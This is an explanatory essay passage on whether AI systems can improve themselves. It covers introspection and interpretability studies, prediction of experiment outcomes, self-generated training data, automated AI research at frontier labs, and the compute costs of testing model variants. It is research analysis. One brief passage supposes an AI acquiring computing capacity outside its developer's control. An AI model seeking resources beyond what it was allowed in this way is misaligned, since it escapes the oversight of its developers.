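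Grammar allows a stricter comparison, which *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, and a researcher can also simply ask it whether the sentence is grammatical. If model A can consult its own knowledge, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of another model, B. Roughly,

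self-access = (fit of A's answers to A's probabilities) − (fit of A's answers to B's probabilities)

If A and B learned from different data, A's answers could fit A's probabilities better than they fit B's, even without introspection. The researchers therefore accounted for how similar the models were, and found that A's answers fit A's probabilities no better than they fit those of a nearly identical model.

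There is, however, some evidence that AI systems can inspect themselves. As Lederman and Mahowald describe it, Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a different model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate. Singh and colleagues point out that it may have simulated itself, working out its answer and then describing it. Doing so requires no knowledge of how it reaches its answers, and would not help it predict what a modified version would do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

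Models seem better at describing tendencies they picked up in training. In a 2025 study that Lederman and Mahowald summarise, Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency when asked. Also in 2025, Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give each factor in a decision a randomly chosen importance. The models accurately reported how much each factor mattered, and Singh and colleagues accept that the models could not have inferred this from the question. But the models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves instead of observing the decision as they made it.

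This self-knowledge is useful, but it concerns behaviour, and an agent could get most of it from its own test results. So the failure to find much privileged access is less damaging to self-improvement than it may sound, because an AI needs correct information about itself whether or not outsiders could get it too. The failure does mean that introspection is not much of a shortcut, and an AI would mostly have to study itself as it would any other network.

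### Studying a copy from the outside

Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what neural networks compute. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. It uses the same calculus as backpropagation. For each layer, it computes how a small change in the activations *h* would shift the activations in the final layer, at the current word and at later ones, and averages the result over a thousand texts:

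*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* and converting the result into word scores gives a list of words that the model is disposed to say at some point, even if not now. Averaging over many texts matters because a calculation on one text would mix this general disposition with how the model uses the concept in that text.

In one trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic" in the early layers, then "nine", and then "seven". In another, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport, and the lens showed "soccer". When they swapped the activation pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model named rugby. So the lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output, and changing the activation patterns it finds can change the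 answer predictably.

But the lens reveals only a small part of what the model represents. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation pattern for each concept into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The expressible part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, but it had most of the influence on what the model said. Swapping one concept's expressible part for another's put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. Most of what the model represents is not in a form that it can report, which may explain why asking a model about itself reveals so little. According to a summary by Anthropic, Claude could still speak fluently and recall simple facts without using the expressible part.

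The basic version of the lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A more serious gap for an AI trying to improve itself is that the lens shows what a model represents on a given text, but not how the weights produce that representation. If the lens shows "bug" while a model reads faulty code, but the model doesn't mention the bug in its answer, the AI knows that the model recognised the bug and failed to report it. The AI could then add training examples in which a model reports what it finds, but it would still have to retrain the model to see whether that worked.

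Findings by Gurnee and colleagues suggested that what a model might say later affects how it reasons now. They therefore trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the ethical concepts from its activations undid most of the improvement. Knowledge about a network's internals had suggested a change that then worked, which is what the argument from self-understanding describes, but people did the reasoning and they still had to run the experiment.

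An AI could do some of this work itself. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 explain what individual neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 respond to, but OpenAI scored most of the explanations as poor. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) lists six other projects that built decoders to read a model's internal states. A model may have an advantage in explaining its own network. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which training a model to explain itself took significantly less data than training it to explain a different model.

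### Guessing the result before the experiment

For self-improvement, the most important question is whether a model can predict what a change to a network will do. Researchers can test this directly by asking the model to predict the effect of a particular change and then running the experiment.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, did this with 288 ideas for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Three language models proposed the ideas and carried them out. In one case, adding a second model and averaging its predictions with those of the original cut the error from 0.432 to 0.361. Five language models then read the code and the proposed change and predicted the new score. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues had 269 ideas to analyse:

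| Model | *R*² | Correct direction | Gain from its favourite idea, compared with the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

*R*² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual changes. It is 1 if the predictions rank and space the ideas perfectly and 0 if they are random. The last column is the square root of *R*², which plays the same role as *h* in the breeder's equation if outcomes follow a bell curve. A prediction is like an unreliable test that doesn't need a training run.

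That can save many runs. If an AI runs ten ideas and measures them perfectly, the best will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If Opus 5.5 ranks a hundred ideas and the AI runs only the top-ranked one, that idea will on average be 0.70 × 2.51, or about 1.76, standard deviations above the mean.

This estimate is probably too generous. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that outcomes would vary. An AI improving itself would choose among ideas that were all meant to help, which are likely to be harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. Every model also underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. That could be a problem if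 a few changes are worth far more than the rest, because an AI might reject the best idea as not worth a compute-intensive run.

Human experts are often bad at such predictions too. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), 25 specialists in language processing judged which of two research ideas had worked better, in 45 pairs selected for difficulty. Five experts judged each pair, and their combined judgements were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

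In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) reports that experts predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly and that some models did slightly better. However, the experts could judge which outcomes they were likely to predict correctly. They were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. The models lacked this judgement, which an AI needs to know when it can safely skip an experiment and rely on its prediction.

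*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested predictions on problems closer to the work of an AI laboratory, such as choosing training data and training language models. The models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments in the same project. *TasteVal* divided each error by the average change in score from one earlier experiment to the next. Using the last score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

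Jaffe and Sherburn also compared models with 24 human experts at designing a series of experiments. At least two experts tried each of the eight problems, and everyone had 40 hours on a single chip. The same coding model carried out the experiments for both people and models, so programming skill made no difference. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

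The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored gains smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The problems also came with a fast and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the ratio for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems this could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component that was new to the research literature, and none of the experts' submissions did either.

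### Which kinds of self-understanding do they have?

Today's systems have largely reached the first level of self-understanding, knowledge of their own behaviour, if they can see their test results. Introspection alone gives them only part of that knowledge.

Today's AI systems have partly reached the second level, knowledge of code and training. A language model can read a training program and explain what each line does, but predicting how an edit will change the trained network is harder. The best models usually predict the direction of the effect correctly but are much less reliable about its size. They make these predictions from code, descriptions and past scores, without examining any weights.

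Little is known about what a large model's weights compute. Interpretability tools can reveal parts of it, and people have occasionally used these findings to choose a better training method. But no AI or human can look at the weights and work out which ones to change to make the model a better researcher.

The first step of the argument from self-understanding is therefore true of the weights. The second step is more doubtful, because a prediction that is only half right can already replace many trials. It is unclear how far this holds for the trials that use the most computing. Bansal and colleagues used small competition problems, and each experiment in *TasteVal* ran on one chip. Good predictions would save the most computing on a full-size training run, but a change that helps a small model does not always help a large one.

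## Can today's AI systems redesign the models they run on?

An AI doesn't need to know which weights to change, because a training program can find the changes. The AI can choose the training data, speed up the program, look for a better training method, or help build a new model. Today's systems do some of each. How independent they are depends on who sets the goals, proposes the changes and judges whether they worked. The systems propose many of the changes, but people still set nearly all the goals and usually decide how to judge the results.

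### A model that writes its own study notes

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, let a language model write its own training data. Their method, SEAL, addresses a weakness of ordinary training. They trained a model with seven billion weights on a short passage and then asked it questions without showing it the passage. It got 33.5% right, hardly better than the 32.7% it got with no training at all. It did better if it first turned the passage into something easier to learn from, much as a student takes notes. Zweiger and colleagues call these notes a self-edit. One round of SEAL works as follows:

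1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits, each of them a list of things that follow from the passage.
2. For each self-edit, a training program makes a copy of the model and trains it on the passage and the list. If θ stands for the original weights, the copy has weights θ′ = train(θ, self-edit).
3. The copy answers questions about the passage from memory. Another model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers against a reference.
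4. The self-edit that produced the best copy gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
5. After 50 passages, the program trains the original model to write more like the 50 winners.

The program selects a way of writing notes and throws the trained copies away. It trains each copy three times to reduce the effect of luck, so a round takes 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 short training runs, or about six hours on two chips.

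After two rounds, the model answered the following shares of questions correctly. In the last column, it had to learn 200 passages at once.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

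On single passages, SEAL's training raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over what the model achieved with the notes it wrote before that training. Changing the instructions for writing the notes added more. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before any SEAL training, to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing what follows from it, accuracy was 49.4%. Two rounds of SEAL with the new instructions then raised it to 55.6%. So the model did learn to teach itself better, but a one-sentence instruction chosen by a person helped at least as much.

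SEAL's results are only weak evidence that a model knows best how to teach itself. On single passages, the model's own notes beat GPT-4.1's by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with 974 questions. With 200 passages, the model's own notes also did better, perhaps because a model learns more easily from text in its own style. But the difference was only 1.6 points before SEAL's training, and the difference afterwards could come from the model's practice, which GPT-4.1 did not have.

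The model's input includes the passage but not the model's weights, because fitting billions of them in is infeasible. The model learns from the rewards which kinds of notes tend to work. Since that depends on its current weights, results from an earlier version can be misleading for a later one, so SEAL collects new results after each update. Self-modification in general has this disadvantage, because some of what a system has learned about improving itself goes out of date when the system changes.

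In a second experiment, Zweiger and colleagues had a smaller model choose its own training settings for visual puzzles from ARC, a test that requires inferring a rule from a few examples. The model chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the examples, and whether to add rotated or resized copies of them. Its choices led to a correct answer in 20% of attempts before SEAL and 72.5% after. Settings that people had worked out earlier succeeded every time, partly because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The test set had only eight puzzles.

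Changing a model's weights can erase some of what it already knows, whereas an agent can usually add a tool to its scaffold without changing the rest of the file. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages and updated it after each one, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because every update changes weights that older knowledge also depends on. The model didn't collapse, and the researchers had done nothing to prevent forgetting. Still, nobody can tell what a model has lost without testing it, so a system that improved itself this way would have to keep retesting its old abilities, which adds work to every round.

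*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. In both projects, however, the model supplied only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure written by people used them to produce new weights. People also chose the passages and supplied the reference answers.

### Faster training code

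Rewriting the training program gives an AI more room for improvement than choosing its data. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. The new code has to pass the same correctness checks as the old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

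This is a large improvement in under a year, on a task that is clearly part of AI research. The task is also about as favourable to an AI as a research task can be, because Anthropic set the goal and the checks, and success was measured by how fast the code ran. Claude could rewrite the code, time it and try again.

A 52-fold speed-up of one program makes research as a whole much less than 52 times as fast. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on running the program, and the program becomes *s* times as fast, then

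speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Suppose running the program takes half of a project's time. Making the program three times as fast then makes the project 1.5 times as fast, and making it 52 times as fast makes the project 1.96 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the project's speed, unless the AI also sped up the other half.

The possible speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code is. If a person can make a program four times as fast in an afternoon, it had a lot of waste in it. Specialists have spent years improving the code that trains the largest models, which is probably why AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved so little of Gemini's training time. Anthropic's test is better evidence that models are improving at this kind of work than of how much time they save in real training.

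### Better training methods

A new training method is harder to check than faster code. It is meant to change what the model learns, so someone has to decide what counts as better.

Researchers have mostly used a single number to judge whether an agent has improved a small model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes several such projects. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch has an agent repeatedly edit the training code of a small transformer and track the loss or the efficiency. The company Prime Intellect ran a large automated search for faster ways to train a language model roughly the size of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and reported that its agents beat the human baseline. Another company, Weco, had a program improve the tools and instructions of an agent that runs experiments. All three projects start from designs that people had already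 made and use guided variation and selection to improve a score that people chose beforehand.

Anthropic gave its agents a more open problem. It asked, roughly, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents had to come up with their own hypotheses, test them and share their findings with other agents working in parallel. Anthropic measured their success on a scale between two scores:

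gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering a quarter of the gap would mean a score of 65%.

Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The comparison isn't quite even, since two people on normal hours would work a total of about 80 hours in a week. But $18,000 is a small sum for a research result, and the agents designed every experiment themselves.

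Anthropic cautions that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models the company sells. The second caveat matters more for self-improvement. An AI trying to build a better successor can run hundreds of experiments on small models but very few on large ones, so it needs methods that work on small models and still work on large ones. Choosing the method that scores best on a small model partly selects for whatever happens to suit small models, and running more small experiments can't remove that bias.

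A separate comparison suggests that Claude's judgement about what to try next is improving. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. As Anthropic says, this doesn't show that the model has better judgement than its researchers, because the comparison included only moments when the researchers had gone wrong. A model could do better at those moments and still be much worse at ordinary decisions. The difference between the two models is more informative, though it still relies on a Claude model to judge the suggestions.

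### How much of the work do AI systems lead?

Building a whole successor involves thousands of tasks, from choosing data to finding out why a training run crashed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of this work AI does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI does everything without a person). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

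Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but was fully autonomous on none of it. Full autonomy would have meant noticing a problem, deciding what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use, all without human involvement.

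Anthropic used its own models for much of the measurement. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. It then used Claude to investigate how people at Anthropic carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude to assign the automation levels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

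If Claude rates its own work too generously, the true figure is lower than 26%. The rise since February may be more reliable, because a constant bias would affect both months. But a scale with only a few levels can make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose that on a typical task people had to step in three times in February and once in August, and that a task counts as "led" when they step in no more than once. The index would jump from near zero to a large share, even if Claude had improved steadily.

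The index also counts work without weighting it by importance. Claude could lead every task of repairing crashed runs and none of deciding which model to train, even though that decision might affect the successor more than all the repairs.

OpenAI gives a similar account of its own research in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

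By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher's agent use would have cost more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. Agents had also taken over much of the troubleshooting. Attendance fell at the regular sessions several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

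People still had to direct the agents. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the successfully completed tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

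These figures measure how much work AI systems do, which is easier to count than how much they speed up progress. For instance, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

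AI help with a new model can also be hard to verify. Kirgis and colleagues report that in July, OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. They add that OpenAI's 81-page document about the models doesn't mention this. The claim may well be true, and it would count as real successor-building, but helping to train a smaller model is easier than building a successor more capable than itself.

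### When nobody supplies a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform when they have to decide for themselves what a good result would look like. They took the central question from each of two AI papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt and whether training can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it learned from. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

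The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, separate credit for chips, and a computer with full internet access. They could also create other agents and get comments from several AI reviewing tools.

The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand. Of the eleven who answered the question, nine expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The researchers who wrote the papers also found the agents' first ideas sensible and much like their own first attempts.

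But both papers failed, one scoring 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped an idea as soon as a test went badly, and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One reviewer called it a "huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work.

The logs show how this happened. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left. Both agents had started with their most ambitious ideas, so by rejecting ideas too quickly they ended up with their least interesting ones. Comments from the AI reviewers didn't help much. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised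 many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have gone back and tried something else.

The experiment is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These problems probably didn't decide the result, because the faults were obvious and the researchers published most of the material for others to check. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced most of the same faults. That agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

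It's less clear how long the result will hold. Stronger models have come out since, including Opus 5.5, which made the best predictions in Bansal and colleagues' test. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time. They say the company deliberately limited the research abilities of Fable 5, the version available to them. A company's private model may therefore be a better researcher than any that outsiders can test.

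After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Fable 5 the full logs and asked it to change the scaffold so that the same failures wouldn't happen again. It placed too much weight on a single example and changed rules throughout the scaffold, but none of the changes addressed the main problems. Fable 5 had more information than the Darwin Gödel Machine's editor and was a far better programmer, but it had no benchmark to show whether an edit had helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine also made many useless edits, but it discarded them after testing.

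The results from Anthropic and from Kirgis and colleagues can be reconciled because their agents got different feedback. Anthropic's agents could see whether an experiment had moved them towards the ceiling. The agents in the Kirgis study had to judge whether an idea had failed or whether they had tested it badly, and they usually judged wrong. So how far AI can automate its own development depends on how much of that work has a reliable score.

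Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the Transformer come years apart and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. Anthropic's argument is fairly strong, since people have made most of their progress in AI by small steps. But when a change improves a small model's score, someone still has to decide whether it is worth trying on a large one, and agents have done worst at that kind of decision.

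### Would another AI do just as well?

The test for privileged access also applies to proposed improvements. If a different AI of equal ability could have proposed a change just as well from the same code, data and test results, the proposal came from ordinary research skill.

By this standard, self-understanding has contributed little so far. In SEAL, when the smaller model was learning a single passage, GPT-4.1's notes taught it almost as well as its own notes did. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that one model could write the self-edits and another could learn from them, so the method doesn't require a model to teach itself. Claude's faster training code would be just as fast if another model had written it. The agents in Anthropic's supervision experiment were improving the training of other models, and they learned what worked by running experiments. As far as the published evidence shows,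 none of these systems chose a change by examining what its own weights compute.

Their developers couldn't have done so either, except in a few cases. According to Kumari's *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes large models as grown more than designed and compares studying them to neuroscience.

Self-understanding would still be useful, even if it were only knowledge of one's own behaviour. Some of the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed came from lacking that knowledge. The agents on Opus 4.8 could check the clock and their spending at any time, yet both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent and a paper that their own reviewer had rejected. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned about work from text written by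 people. A person with seven hours left before a deadline might reasonably stop, but an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. The agents would have planned better if they had known this about themselves, and they could learn it from their own logs.

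## How much spare computing does testing variants take, and who has it?

An AI can use spare computing to run more copies of itself, which read logs, write code and propose changes, or to make and test the variants those copies propose. These uses take vastly different amounts of computing, although the argument from self-understanding combines them into one demand. An extra copy of a trained model only needs chips to run on, while a variant with new weights needs a training run before anyone can test it.

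### Copies that think

A company that has just trained a model has enough chips to run a great many copies of it. Two rules of thumb give a rough number. For a model with *N* weights, generating one token (a word or part of a word) takes about 2*N* arithmetic operations. Training on one token takes about three times as many, or 6*N*, because it also uses backpropagation.

Training on *D* tokens therefore takes 6*ND* operations. If a cluster of chips does this in *t* seconds, it performs 6*ND*/*t* operations per second. A copy that writes *s* tokens per second needs 2*Ns*. Dividing one by the other gives

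number of copies = (6*ND*/*t*) / (2*Ns*) = 3*D* / (*t* × *s*)

A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could run about 100,000 copies of it, each writing 50 tokens per second. This estimate doesn't depend on the model's size, because training the model and running it both take computing in proportion to its size.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words per second. The formula gives a similar result, about 400,000 copies, when each is slowed to 13 tokens, or roughly ten words, per second. Eth and Davidson also explain that the number keeps growing as developers get more computing for training. A developer with 100 times as much does best to make the model about 10 times as large and train it on 10 times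 as much data. Each copy then takes only 10 times as much computing to run, so the larger cluster can run 10 times as many.

In practice the number is lower, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Training can process whole passages at once, but a model that is writing must finish each token before it starts the next, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that ordinary training reaches 15–35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, which involves generating a lot of text, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The 100,000 copies become about 35,000 if generation is a third as efficient as training, or about 10,000 if it is a tenth as efficient.

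A copy may also get much less done than a human researcher in the same time. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first systems able to automate AI research will need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people. They expect this ratio to fall quickly as the software becomes more efficient.

### What one test costs

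Denain and Wu convert a training run into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used for several OpenAI models, with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and a price of $2 per chip-hour. The last column divides $4.5 billion by each cost. OpenAI spent roughly that much on computing for research and development in 2024, not counting the final training runs of the models it released.

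| What changes | Example | Cost of one test | Tests for $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scaffold | One variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine | $275 | 16 million |
| The weights, by fine-tuning | 1% of the operations used to train GPT-4o mini | $180,000 | 25,000 |
| The weights, by a small training run | GPT-4o mini | $7 million | 640 |
| The weights, by a full frontier run | GPT-4.5 | $370 million | 12 |

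The scaffold figure is the $22,000 cost of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search divided by its 80 variants. The others are middle values of wide ranges. Training GPT-4.5, for example, took 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to between $130 million and $1.2 billion. The fine-tuning figure is based on 10% utilisation, and the figure for the small training run on 25%.

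The computing needed varies most for fine-tuning. Epoch AI assumes that fine-tuning OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models took 1% to 30% as much computing as training the models they started from. Each short training run in SEAL, the system that writes its own study notes, used about a minute of one chip's time, which costs about three cents. So an AI can test thousands of changes to a small model's weights for the price of a laptop, while a dozen tests on a frontier model would use up a large company's annual budget for experiments.

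Testing variants at frontier scale also takes too long for many rounds of selection. If each run takes four months, a company can complete three rounds a year, with four variants in each.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses a similar calculation to argue against a takeoff within days. In this account, each step of self-improvement requires a better design or learning algorithm and then a new training run, so the available chips limit how short a step can be. The post assumes the world has about a million high-end chips, which together could perform roughly 10²⁶ operations per day. If training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations and the next level takes ten times as many, the next step would take ten days even using all of those chips. If training a human-level AI takes only a hundredth as many operations, about three steps might fit into a week.

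The post was written when GPT-4 was among the largest models, and there are far more chips now. Its reasoning still holds for changes that require training a new model from scratch, but it applies only weakly to fine-tuning and not at all to a better scaffold.

Testing a frontier variant takes little computing compared with making it. OpenAI reports in *GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it used about 700,000 chip-hours, measured in the older A100 chip, on automated attempts to make its new models misbehave before release. The middle estimate for training GPT-4.5 is about 185 million hours on the faster H100. These are different models, but a test as thorough as OpenAI's would add less than half a percent to the chip-hours of a run like GPT-4.5's.

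### Who has the computing

The best public breakdown of a leading company's computing is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research computing and $5 billion for all research and development, including training. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

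Epoch AI warns that these figures aren't completely reliable. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of the year. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

By this estimate, OpenAI spent nearly three times as much on developing models as on running them for users, so most of its computing was spare capacity. The argument's fourth step, that spare capacity will be scarce, is therefore wrong about an AI whose developer gives it access to that capacity. Researchers at such companies still compete for chips because they have more ideas than they can test.

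Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6% of research and development computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Companies that are catching up might need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. Neither Chinese company's one-year budget, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai, would have covered the middle estimate of the cost of GPT-4.5's final run.

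There is no equally detailed breakdown of OpenAI's more recent spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, and that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on all computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

It is even less clear how much of this computing goes to AI systems that do research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, looked for data on what companies spend on running AI for research and found almost none. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for running coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. That means the share was at most 1% at the start, and it may still have been small at the end.

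Anthropic had roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal research platform in September 2026. If they all wrote 50 tokens per second continuously, they would occupy most of the example cluster, assuming generation is a third as efficient as training. They probably use less, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. But a chip running an agent can't run an experiment, so a company with too many agents would have too few chips left to test their proposals.

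A test needs more than chips. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for training AI agents, says that a shortage of human experts limits how fast they can be made, and that trying to go faster would produce low-quality work. The shortage matters most for skills that a program can't mark automatically.

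Much of the world's computing capacity is outside the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably isn't used for frontier AI. An AI without its developer's computers would have to find capacity elsewhere.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce experiments?

If thinking is plentiful and experiments are scarce, the speed of progress depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A hundred agents could discuss an experiment before running it, stop it early if it is going badly, or rewrite the code to need fewer chips. But at some point they would have nothing useful to do until a result came in.

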